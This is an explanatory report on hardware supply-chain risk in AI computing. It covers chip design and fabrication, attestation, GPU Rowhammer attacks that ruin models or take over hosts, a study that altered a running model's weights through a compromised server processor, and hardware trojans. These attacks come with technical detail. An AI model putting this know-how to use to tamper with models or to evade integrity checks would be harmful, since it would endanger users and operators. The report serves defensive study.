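# Secure open processors and hardware supply-chain risk in AI computing

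## How is an AI chip made, and whom must its user trust?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a similar chip. Data centres hold thousands of them, and nearly everyone who trains or uses a large model relies on accelerators that other companies designed, manufactured and assembled, and in many cases still own. Hardware supply-chain risk is the possibility that someone along that chain alters, weakens or counterfeits the equipment before it reaches its user, or keeps a copy of a secret that the equipment holds. Users have few ways to detect this, because the chip has tens of billions of transistors inside a sealed package and its maker treats the design as a trade secret.

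One response to supply-chain risk is the secure open processor, whose designers publish some or all of the design so that outsiders can search it for flaws and, in principle, compare the finished chip with it. "Open" can mean anything from publishing a list of the processor's commands to publishing the complete drawing from which a factory works. How much this helps depends on how the chip is made and who handles it along the way.

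No single company or country carries out every step, mostly because dividing the work lowers costs. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, cites a 2021 estimate that chips cost 35 to 65 per cent less than they would if each region made its own. The same 2021 analysis found at least 50 points in the chain where one region held more than 65 per cent of the world market.

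### From specification to drawing

Work on an accelerator begins with a specification of what the chip must compute, how fast, and with how much power. The specification includes the instruction set architecture (ISA), a document that lists the commands a processor can execute. Many different circuit designs can implement the same ISA, and engineers call each of these designs a core.

Nvidia and AMD design their own accelerators, while Google and Amazon bring in outside firms. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI chip industry, Broadcom is Google's long-running partner on its TPU chips, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's in-house team on Trainium. Two or three companies can therefore be involved in designing one accelerator, each with its own staff and access to the plans.

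The engineers write the chip's logic as source code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data move between the chip's storage cells and what happens to them on the way. One line might switch an output off whenever inputs A and B are both on or inputs C and D are both on. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an account of the chip supply chain for blockchain developers, explains that designers often license finished circuit blocks, such as memory controllers, from companies like Cadence, Synopsys, Rambus or SiFive, on terms that forbid publishing them. The design team or a block supplier could add logic that the specification does not mention. But the code is still readable at this stage, so colleagues who review it have a better chance of noticing an addition than anyone later in the chain.

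Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the code into a design that a factory can make. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. Another tool places the gates and routes the wires, which takes dozens of iterations over two to three months. This produces the layout, a layered drawing of the chip in the GDSII file format. The tools use a process design kit (PDK), a set of building blocks and rules for one manufacturing process. The PDK comes from the foundry, the company that manufactures chips designed by other companies.

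*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) reports more than 25,000 such rules for a 3-nanometre process, and 50 to 200 billion transistors in a flagship chip. No engineer can check a layout of that size by eye, so more software checks whether signals arrive in time, whether the layout obeys the foundry's rules and whether it still matches the intended circuit. When everything passes, the designer sends the layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The whole path from RTL takes 12 to 24 months, and verification takes up 60 to 70 per cent of the design time. Verification looks for mistakes that stop the chip from doing what its specification requires, so it can miss a hidden extra function that stays idle during the tests.

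An EDA vendor, or an intruder in its systems, could alter a design while the tools translate it. The designer receives the netlist and the layout, but can read files of that size only through other EDA tools, most of which come from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Kundojjala and colleagues put the three companies' combined share above 85 per cent, in a market that includes circuit blocks, test hardware and the simulation company Ansys, which Synopsys bought in 2025. *Synopsys Reportedly to Slash 10% of Workforce After $35 Billion Ansys Acquisition* (2025), from the market researcher TrendForce, gives a lower combined forecast of 75 per cent for 2025, with 32 per cent for Cadence, 30 for Synopsys and 13 for Siemens.

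The market shares of individual tools matter more for trust than either total, because each design passes through a particular synthesis tool and a particular layout checker. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Synopsys's main synthesis tool has 84 to 85 per cent of its niche, its timing checker more than 90 per cent, and Siemens's layout checker more than 85 per cent. Foundries also prescribe which checking tools their customers must use before tape-out. A designer who distrusts one of these products therefore has hardly any alternatives.

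### From drawing to silicon

The next step is to turn the layout into masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer of the circuit onto a silicon disc called a wafer. A set of masks for a leading-edge chip costs about $40 million. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that if the chip then has a fault, another attempt would cost $50–100 million and cause a delay of six to twelve months. Each 12-inch wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, the bare chips before packaging.

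A foundry holds the complete layout and controls every layer of the chip, so it could add, remove or resize transistors. The designer's engineers can run the finished chip, measure it and compare its behaviour with their simulations, but they need specialised imaging to see the circuit. Flashbots points out that this gets harder as features shrink, because current imaging techniques have limited precision. Users are in a weaker position than designers because they have no layout to compare the chip with. Foundries' secrecy agreements with designers cover the layout as well as the PDK.

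Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge chips, including the main dies for the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC had 90 per cent of world capacity at 5 nanometres and below in 2024 and 2025, with a range of 85 to 95. Epoch AI based that range on analysts' estimates, some of which may also count the older 7-nanometre generation. (The nanometre figures are now more names for process generations than measurements.) The widely quoted figure of 92 per cent was Taiwan's share of advanced logic chips some years ago, not the output of a single plant.

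TSMC's share is lower when old and new processes are counted together. In the second quarter of 2026 it took 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue, while Samsung took 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). OECD's *The chip landscape* instead counts capacity by location for logic chips below 20 nanometres. Its data for September 2025 show a monthly capacity of 1.55 million wafers in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China, all converted to 8-inch wafers.

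TSMC also spreads its own production over many sites. Its annual report for 2025 lists nine wafer plants in Taiwan, four of them very large 12-inch fabs, and others in Nanjing and Arizona. TrendForce (2025) expects Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall from 71 per cent in 2021 to 58 per cent in 2030, as the United States and China build more. This spread protects well against an earthquake or a blockade. It protects much less against tampering, because the customer must trust TSMC whichever of its plants makes the chip.

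### Memory, packaging and test

An accelerator die needs fast memory beside it. TSMC's packaging method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places the die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes the interposer as a thin silicon layer of dense, short wiring. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 per cent of component spending on AI chips at the end of 2025, compared with 13 to 14 per cent for logic dies.

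Epoch AI describes CoWoS capacity as "essentially controlled by TSMC". That control is loosening a little. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* reports orders spilling over to the packaging firms SPIL and Amkor and to Intel, and DIGITIMES expects 28 per cent of the 1.3 million wafers of total capacity in 2026 to be "CoWoS-like". A buyer who needs many accelerators soon still has almost no choice of packager.

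An accelerator is sold roughly ten weeks after its wafer is finished. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and then packaging, final assembly and more testing take about eight. Flashbots counts up to ten parties with access to a chip during these steps. Any of them could swap a die, add a component or pass off a reject as a good part. The next company receives a closed package with a marking on the lid, along with test results that show only that the part works.

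### Keys, firmware and the server

To prove its identity over a network, a chip needs a secret key, a number it uses to sign messages so that others can check the signatures but cannot forge them. The key and the small circuit around it form the root of trust, on which all the machine's later security checks depend. Companies commonly use key injection, in which they generate the key outside the chip and burn it into tiny fuses on the silicon. Flashbots rejects this method outright, because whoever generated the key can keep a copy. Other designs avoid this problem by having the chip generate its own key, but someone might still read the key out before the chip's protections are active. A copied key is harder to detect than a malicious circuit, which is physically present on the chip, because copying leaves no mark.

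Board makers then mount the package on a circuit board with its power supply, and server makers combine the boards with ordinary processors, storage, network cards and cooling. Many of these parts contain firmware, which is low-level software that is stored in a device and runs before or beneath the operating system. Anyone who writes or updates firmware can change how the machine behaves without changing the silicon, and the operating system has few independent ways to check it. Some firmware is as closed as the chip. For example, the protected modes of Intel's processors depend on microcode, the innermost layer of instructions, which outsiders cannot audit.

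A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. Chips with TEEs mostly go to cloud providers, which rent time on them to remote users. To confirm that a program runs inside a TEE, the user relies on attestation, a signed statement by a machine about its identity and the software it runs. When the machine starts, its root of trust checks the firmware and signs a report. An attestation service checks the signature against a list of public keys it received during manufacturing, and issues a certificate if everything matches. The user checks the certificate, and the approved firmware can then attest to further software in the same way.

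Intel designs and manufactures the chips for SGX and TDX, two widely used TEEs, and runs the attestation service. The certificate the user receives is therefore Intel's statement about its own product.

### Six assumptions behind a sealed chip

Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, breaks the user's position down into six assumptions. Bellemare, a researcher at Cornell Tech, had products such as SGX in mind, but the list serves as a checklist for any sealed chip that attests to its own state:

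1. Design: the chip's design is as secure as its maker claims.
2. Manufacture: the physical chip follows that design.
3. Key creation: nobody, the manufacturer included, learned the root key while it came into being.
4. Key protection: a person with the finished chip in hand cannot extract the key cheaply or easily.
5. Leak-free computation: work inside the protected area does not give its data away through side channels, which are unintended traces such as timing or power use.
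6. Unforgeable attestation: nobody can produce a valid report except a genuine chip in the state that the report describes.

The assumptions depend on one another. If the root key leaks, whether at the factory or later, attestation fails however good the design is. Failures can also happen at an honest company, because designers make mistakes and, according to earlier research that Bellemare quotes, a single malicious employee can compromise a part that ends up in many products.

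Commercial TEEs promise least about protecting keys and preventing leaks during computation. Their makers generally exclude physical attacks from the guarantee, so some users run TEEs only at a large cloud provider and rely on it to keep attackers away from the machines. Bellemare objects that this brings back a trusted party, which the technology was supposed to remove. The objection matters most to the intended readers, blockchain developers who want to depend on nobody. A company that already entrusts its business to a cloud provider may find the arrangement acceptable. But even a careful provider can't check the chip's design, manufacture or key creation any better than its customers can, because it bought the same chip from the same maker.

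### Why readable source code is not enough

Publishing the RTL would let outsiders examine the design, but manufacture might not be the only step left to worry about. The classic reason is an attack described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson. The attack works through a compiler, the program that translates source code into the form a machine runs.

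Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password of Thompson's choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so Thompson added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself, it inserted both alterations into the copy. After compiling the compiler once this way, Thompson could delete every trace from the source. Each new login program still contained the extra password, even though the source code of both programs was clean. Thompson concluded that scrutinizing source code, however closely, does not protect a user from untrusted tools. The same attack could be hidden in any program that handles other programs, down to "hardware microcode", and would be harder to detect at lower levels.

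Designing a chip is like compiling software. The RTL corresponds to the source code, the synthesis and layout tools to the compiler, and the layout to the finished program. Compromised tools can therefore produce a malicious layout from clean RTL, and someone could also have altered the software that compares the two. The foundry then uses a physical process to turn the layout into a chip rather than another file.

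Software developers can partly defend against Thompson's attack with a method from David A. Wheeler's 2009 doctoral dissertation. They rebuild the suspect compiler from its source with the help of an independent compiler and compare the results bit for bit. Chip designers cannot do this with the large EDA vendors' tools, because the method needs source code that those vendors do not publish. A designer can still check a netlist against the RTL with a rival vendor's tool, so an attacker would have to corrupt both products. The designer cannot take that approach much further, because there are only three main suppliers and foundries prescribe the final checks.

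## What can compromised hardware do to an AI system?

Software safeguards, from an operating system's access rules to a chatbot's safety filter, are instructions that a processor carries out on numbers in memory. If the processor skips an instruction, or the memory returns a different number from the one a program stored, the program continues with the wrong result. A second program that checks the first usually runs on the same machine, so it depends on the same hardware. Encryption does not remove the problem, because a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing with it.

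Hardware flaws are also slow to repair. NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025) describes a flaw that reveals what data trained a model. The spying program that exploits it needs no special permissions. According to ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data*, the researchers warned that a redesigned chip could take years to reach users, while a workaround in the operating system would reduce speed and use more energy. They also said that attacks on hardware can get round any encryption, sandboxing or privilege control. The flaw they found only lets an attacker infer facts about the training data, not take over the machine.

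### Theft, silent change, denial of service and false evidence

The most valuable secrets on an accelerator are users' data and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. In December 2024, a team at NC State published the first successful model extraction from Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices outside data centres. The attack used a side channel and recovered the model's layer structure but not its weights, so it fell far short of stealing a large model. It would also be hard for a malicious chip to send out a large model's weights unnoticed, because a trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes. A 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, so it would be much easier to leak.

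Compromised hardware can alter a model's weights or introduce arithmetic errors, which can silently change the model's behaviour on every subject or only on those the attacker chooses. Denial of service is a cruder attack in which the equipment stops working, so the owner knows something is wrong.

Compromised hardware could falsify attestation, the signed report that a remote user relies on to check what a machine is running. In Nvidia's version, a remote service compares a report from the GPU and measurements from the main processor with a list of approved values. If they match, the machine can receive secrets such as the key that decrypts a model, so hardware that signed a false report could obtain that key. Nvidia describes this check as typically a one-time event at start-up, so if someone tampered with a machine afterward, it would already have passed. False reports would also undermine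 any international agreement that relied on chips to show how their owners use them.

The main public experiments on AI hardware used genuine chips with physical weaknesses or weak settings, not chips altered in a factory. They are still a good guide to how small a change can compromise an AI system.

### One flipped bit

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that a program on an Nvidia GPU can change another program's data without writing to it. GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells form rows. To read a cell, the memory chip must open its whole row, which drains a little charge from the rows nearby. On the GPU where the attack worked, the chip restores the charge every 23 milliseconds. If a program opens one row often enough within that time, a cell in a neighbouring row loses so much charge that its bit flips. The attack required at least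 12,300 openings.

Security researchers call this method Rowhammer and have used it against the memory of ordinary processors for over a decade. GPUs were harder to attack because their memory responds about four times more slowly and Nvidia does not publish how memory addresses map to rows. The team worked out the mapping from small differences in timing and ran many threads in parallel to open rows faster. The memory also has a built-in defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows. It could track only 16 rows in each bank, or section, so the team overwhelmed it by opening more than that.

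The team tested four memory banks on each of three GPUs, for 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. They found none on a laptop RTX 3080, which uses different GDDR6 chips, or on an A100, a data-centre accelerator with HBM. The A100 result is limited evidence of safety, because its memory corrects single errors internally and may have hidden some flips.

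The team assumed that attacker and victim take turns on the same GPU, as they can on some cloud services, and that the attacker has only an ordinary user's rights. The attacker finds a weak memory cell and frees the memory containing it, and the victim's model then loads there. The victims were five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. One flipped bit cut the accuracy of one of them, ResNet50, from 80.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent, about the same as random guessing on a test with 1,000 image categories. The attacker cannot choose which weight lands on the weak cell, but eight tries were enough on average to destroy 99 per cent of the models' accuracy.

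One bit can do so much because of the way computers store fractions. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the whole number E and the fraction bits spell F, an ordinary value is

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

A weight of 0.5, or 2^(−1), has the exponent bits 01110, which is 14 in binary. If the first bit flips from 0 to 1, the exponent bits become 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, so it multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Most weights in a trained network lie between −1 and 1, where this bit is 0, so they are vulnerable to the same flip. The enlarged weight then dominates every sum it enters, and later layers pass the error on.

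Flips elsewhere are nearly harmless. Two of the four flips the team tried on the models landed in the fraction bits, where they changed a weight by at most about 6 per cent and accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The team found no flip in the right place to seriously damage 32-bit weights, but expected a longer search to find one. An owner would soon notice a model that started guessing at random, so GPUHammer is better suited to sabotage than to quiet manipulation.

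Nvidia's main advice is to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the GPU repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory and detect two. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.5 per cent of the memory, cuts memory bandwidth by up to 12 per cent and slows AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent. It is off by default on GPUs of this type. Newer GPUs such as the H100 and the RTX 5090 correct single errors inside the memory chips by default.

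### The 2026 attacks on GPU memory

Other researchers soon used bit flips to take over machines rather than damage models. They targeted the page tables, which record what part of memory each program may use. An attacker who corrupts the right entry can read and write other programs' memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that two independent teams gained full control of the host computer's memory this way. A circuit called the IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, and both attacks required it to be off, as it is by default on many machines.

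GPUBreach, a follow-up attack from the University of Toronto, worked even with the IOMMU enabled. According to the university's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, an attacker who shares a machine with a victim can steal cryptographic keys during the short time they are in GPU memory. The team also changed a single instruction in an Nvidia mathematics library that most AI systems use, which again cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80 per cent to roughly zero and hardly affected response time.

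Turning on ECC stopped all of these attacks until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to cause far more bit flips. Earlier attacks spent as much time on decoy rows, which divert the built-in defence, as on the rows next to the target. GPUThor opens the neighbouring rows much more often.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000, ECC off | Result | Worked only with |
|---|---|---|---|
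| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image models | ECC off |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | ECC off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashes; higher privileges | Neither off |

With so many flips, some fall in the same small block of memory. GPUThor reports 387 double flips across four GPU models, which ECC can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which ECC can miss. With ECC on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour. Recovery on a cloud service can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker could keep a rented GPU out of use for much of the day. The attacker can also gain higher privileges, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after it detects a double flip, and programs keep using the corrupted data until then.

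All the flips in the table come from GDDR6 memory, whereas the largest AI accelerators use HBM. HBM is not immune in principle, though. Earlier laboratory tests cited in the GPUHammer paper found flips in HBM2, an older generation, after a row was opened around 20,000 times. A cloud company can prevent one customer from using the attack on another's data by giving each customer a whole GPU or a separate section of its memory.

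### Changing a model after it has passed its checks

An attacker who can write directly to memory can choose which weights to change instead of relying on chance bit flips. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a study made with Nvidia in which Eclypsium's researchers altered the weights of a running model. Eclypsium sells a product that checks the hardware and firmware of AI servers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

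The study assumed that the attacker already controlled one of two helper processors. These were the data processing unit (DPU), which typically handles a server's network traffic, and the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators run a server remotely. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, adds that the attacker needed certain security settings to be off. From the DPU, the attacker could then read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

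In one test, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the attack took less than a minute and users noticed nothing. The same approach could affect code that a model writes. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the study's example of a model that starts to favour unsafe software components.

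Operators commonly verify a model's file when they load it, but here the file was intact while the weights in memory, which produce the answers, had changed. The study calls this mismatch an "integrity gap," as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). Software that watches the main processor can also miss the change, because the DPU and BMC run their own firmware. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own account, says the attack is not visible to traditional security controls.

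Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Eclypsium agrees that defences exist but says they depend on how operators configure them. Two independent specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible. The study is good evidence that an intruder at this level can steer a model's answers, but much weaker evidence about how often intruders could get that far, because it started with the helper processor already compromised.

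Firmware is attractive to intruders partly because malicious code can persist there. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious code in a rented server's baseboard management controller (BMC) could survive both a reinstall of the operating system and the server's transfer to the next customer.

### When is hardware worth an attacker's trouble?

Most attackers have easier ways into an AI system than compromising its hardware. Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* (2024) notes that most cyberattacks that make national news begin with a flaw in software or a company's network. The pattern still held in November 2026, when *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) listed a few weeks' incidents, including breaches at 1Password and Lightning AI, lost user keys at Railway and OpenCode, and an attack through LiteLLM, a software library for AI applications.

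Attackers can also tamper with a model using only software. In *Hands Off* (2026), Stojaczyk and Tinoco used a malicious Python module to rewrite weights in GPU memory and corrupt a model's answers. They work for Stealthium, which sells a tool to detect such changes. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes a flaw in one Nvidia program that let researchers persistently poison a model. Nvidia fixed it with an update, which is seldom possible for a flaw in silicon. Even in the Eclypsium study, the easiest target was the host computer with its operating system and drivers.

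How much hardware matters therefore depends on who is attacking. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer can probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals who make opportunistic attempts;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the standard operations of leading cyber powers;
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

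Attackers in the first three groups will usually do better with a stolen password, an unpatched server or a dishonest employee than with a hardware attack. Rowhammer is a partial exception, because a skilled attacker can use it without access to a factory, by renting time on a shared GPU with vulnerable memory.

Altering a chip or its firmware before delivery makes more sense for a state. A state may have legal power over a supplier and can wait years for a result, and one altered component can reach many customers. The best targets are those an attacker can exploit by stealing a small secret, such as an encryption key, or by making a small change, such as to a model that advises a government. RAND's levels concern stolen weights and barely cover sabotage, which does not require moving terabytes of data out of a building.

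A developer aiming for the third level will gain more from applying patches and limiting staff access than from inspecting chips. A developer aiming for the fifth level also needs to guard against compromised chips, because a state that finds the software and staff well protected will look for a way in through the suppliers.

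## How can a chip be altered during design or manufacture?

A supplier, or someone who works for one, can change the circuit before the user receives the chip. Engineers call such a malicious change a hardware trojan. Most trojans have a trigger, which is a circuit that monitors the chip for a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage once that condition occurs. A payload might copy a secret key to where the attacker can read it, corrupt a calculation or drain power. Some trojans have no trigger and act all the time, which gives testers and users more chances to notice them.

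### Why testing rarely sets off a trojan

A trigger can compare each 64-bit number on a set of internal wires with one secret value. Flashbots estimates that this comparison takes more than 100 logic gates, or over 400 transistors. In a flagship chip with 50 billion transistors or more, that is less than one transistor in 100 million.

There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester who tries a billion values a second would need

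2^64 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 1.8 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years

to try them all. A whole day of testing at that speed has about one chance in 213,000 of finding the value. The attacker can also lengthen the search very cheaply, because each extra bit adds only a gate or two but doubles the number of values. A trigger that requires several events in the right order is harder still to set off by accident.

Engineers choose inputs for factory tests to check whether each gate in the design works. A gate that the foundry added is not in the design, so they don't choose inputs to exercise it.

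### Who could insert one, and what would they leave behind?

The supplier of a bought-in circuit block can add a trojan without breaking in anywhere, because customers put the block into their chips themselves. The supplier knows the whole block but may know little about the rest of the chip, which hardly matters if the block is a processor core. Researchers led by King built a processor trojan that gave an outsider complete control when a particular network packet arrived. The extra logic is in the delivered code and in every file that the design tools derive from it, so the finished chip matches its layout exactly and comparing the two does not reveal the trojan.

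A dishonest engineer at the design company knows what each signal does and may also know the test plan. To alter the chip, the engineer needs permission to edit the RTL or, later, the layout. Edits to the RTL leave a record, but few people would notice a change in the layout.

An attacker can also alter a chip through the software used to design it. *DELTA* (2022), a paper on trojan triggers, lists malicious design tools among the routes for digital trojans. The attacker must corrupt a vendor's product or a customer's copy of it, and the corrupted tool must then recognise a worthwhile target in designs the attacker has never seen. That is probably easiest with standard circuits, such as those for published encryption algorithms. The RTL stays clean, as the source code did in Thompson's attack, but a rival vendor's tool could reveal the change in the netlist. The corrupted software may also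 remain on the customer's computers as evidence.

Foundry staff have the complete layout but no source code and no names for the signals. To alter the chip usefully, an attacker among them would have to reconstruct the netlist from the layout and then work out which of its many unlabelled storage cells matter. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) found that ordinary layout-checking software can do the first step, and they did the second by simulating the circuit. They add that a public specification makes the work easier, which is a disadvantage of open designs. The attacker would also have to work fast, because a delay in production might make colleagues suspicious. The altered silicon would no longer match the designer's unaltered files, so an honest designer with good enough imaging could find the change.

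The last chance to alter a chip before production is when the foundry or its supplier makes the masks. Schneier on Security's *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* notes that one kind of trojan can still be inserted at this stage, because it neither adds circuits nor rearranges the existing ones. Every chip printed with the altered mask would carry the change, and the mask would be evidence of the tampering for as long as someone kept it.

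### Trojans that change no wiring

A dopant-level trojan alters a chip's dopants, the traces of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon. Dopants make each small region of a transistor either p-type or n-type, which determines how it conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker could sabotage a circuit by swapping the type in a few regions.

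Their simplest example is an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. One of its transistors connects the output to the power supply, and the other connects it to ground. With the wrong dopants, the first transistor conducts all the time and the second never does, so the gate always outputs 1. The metal wiring and the outlines of the transistors do not change, so photographs of those layers still match the designer's layout.

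The team then applied the method to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such numbers as secret keys. The generator holds two 128-bit values, a key K and a counter c, and produces each random number r by encrypting c with the AES cipher:

r = AES_K(c)

The trojan fixes all of K, and all but n bits of c, at values that the attacker knows. The output still looks random to everyone else, because AES scrambles its input thoroughly, but the attacker needs to try only 2^n possibilities instead of 2^128. If n is 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which takes a few seconds at a billion guesses a second. The output of this version passed the standard statistical tests from NIST, the American standards institute. The trojan changes only four transistors in each of 224 storage cells, or 896 in all.

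The generator also tests itself whenever the computer starts, by processing a predetermined input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored value. Many wrong results have the same checksum as the right one, so an attacker can choose fixed bits that let the test pass. The paper's extended version, *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), explains why this was the only test the trojan had to pass. Intel had left out the usual test connections because a physical attacker could misuse them. This was a reasonable precaution, but it also prevented honest testers from using those connections to inspect the generator.

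In a second experiment, the team altered two gates in an encryption circuit designed to resist power analysis, which infers secrets from a chip's power use. The gates still gave the right outputs but used about 1.8 times as much energy for one combination of inputs. Anyone who knew this pattern could recover the key from simulated power measurements, while the common attacks the team tried worked no better than before.

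Becker and colleagues ran simulations but did not manufacture a chip. Manufacture seems feasible, though, because a commercial product already uses very similar dopant changes to hide circuits from copyists. A year later, other researchers made such changes visible by removing more of the chip's layers, which weakens Becker and colleagues' claim that optical inspection cannot find the trojan. Removing those layers costs an estimated 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring.

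### A trigger that stores electric charge

Dopant trojans can only modify existing circuits, so it is hard to give them a sophisticated trigger. But a conventional trigger needs dozens of extra gates, which an inspector might find. Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan avoided both problems with an analogue circuit, which works with gradually changing voltages instead of 0s and 1s.

The main part of their trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches on, a smaller capacitor passes it a little charge. If the main capacitor starts at voltage V₀ and the supply voltage is V, its voltage rises by

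ΔV = C_small × (V − V₀) ÷ (C_small + C_main)

where C_small and C_main are the capacitances, or how much charge each capacitor holds per volt. Charge also leaks away all the time. In normal use the wire switches so seldom that the voltage stays near zero. When the wire switches rapidly, charge arrives faster than it leaks away, and above a certain voltage the circuit forces one bit in the processor to a new value. The trigger resets itself a few microseconds after the switching stops.

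The team built this trojan into the OR1200, an open-source processor, and fabricated it in a 65-nanometre process. Their payload changed the bit that determines whether a program has the operating system's full powers. The trigger wire signalled division by zero, which ordinary programs rarely attempt many times in a row. A program without special rights could therefore take control of the processor by repeatedly dividing by zero.

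The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. None of five ordinary benchmark programs set it off at any of these temperatures. The analogue trigger fits into as little as one gate, whereas a digital version needed 91 cells. In simulations, the analogue trigger used at most half a microwatt, too little to stand out from the 3-microwatt variation in the team's power measurements. It delayed the signal on the wire by about 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds.

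Yang and colleagues had designed the chip's layout themselves, which gave them an advantage that a foundry's staff would lack. They expected a large commercial processor to be an easier target because it has more suitable wires, but they did not test one.

They concluded that trusted circuits would have to monitor the untrusted ones while the chip runs. Hou, He and colleagues (2018), in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, proposed an on-chip detector for this type of trojan. But the same foundry usually makes the detector too, and Becker and colleagues had already warned that an attacker can tamper with detection circuits as well as the circuits they guard.

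### Can a designer leave no room for a trojan?

Standard cells, the building blocks of digital circuits, typically fill only 60 to 70 per cent of a chip's area, because the wires need space. An attacker at the foundry can insert a trojan by putting extra gates in the gaps. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) measured how much room existing defences still left, casting doubt on some researchers' earlier argument that nobody could insert a trojan into a sufficiently dense layout.

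Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, tested layout defences against hardware Trojans in a contest. Fourteen teams registered and four passed the qualifying round. The four teams' 23 designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours on their defences, while three attackers spent about 1,080 hours. The teams worked on six encryption and hashing circuits of 9,700 to 264,000 cells each, using commercial design software and a realistic 7-nanometre design kit made for universities.

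The defenders shrank the chips, rearranged cells and added components to fill the gaps. Every layout still had to work correctly, meet its timing requirements and follow all the manufacturing rules. The organisers banned the spare and filler cells that designers normally put into gaps, because an attacker can remove them without harming the circuit.

Half of each team's score measured security, and the other half measured the effect on power, area and timing. The security half took account of free wiring tracks and "exploitable regions", which the organisers defined as 20 or more adjoining empty cell sites. It also measured how many problems the attackers had when inserting real trojans. They had written 36, six for each circuit, to leak secrets, cause errors or waste power. Each trojan increased the number of cells by less than 0.5 per cent.

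The defenders made the layouts much denser. The hashing circuit, for example, went from 71 per cent full to between 91 and 95 per cent. But no team filled every gap, and the attackers could make more room by removing redundant components, including some that the defenders had added. Their most aggressive method inserted every trojan into every layout. Most of these insertions broke timing or manufacturing rules, however, and a foundry probably could not have produced the chip without repairs.

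After the contest, the attackers improved their software and tried again on the layouts of the three best teams. Knechtel and colleagues give these results for insertions that broke no rules:

| Layouts | Original methods | Improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| Team A (third place) | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Team B (winner) | 0 of 36 | 9 of 36 |
| Team C (second place) | 1 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| All three, before repairs | 1 of 108 | 18 of 108 |
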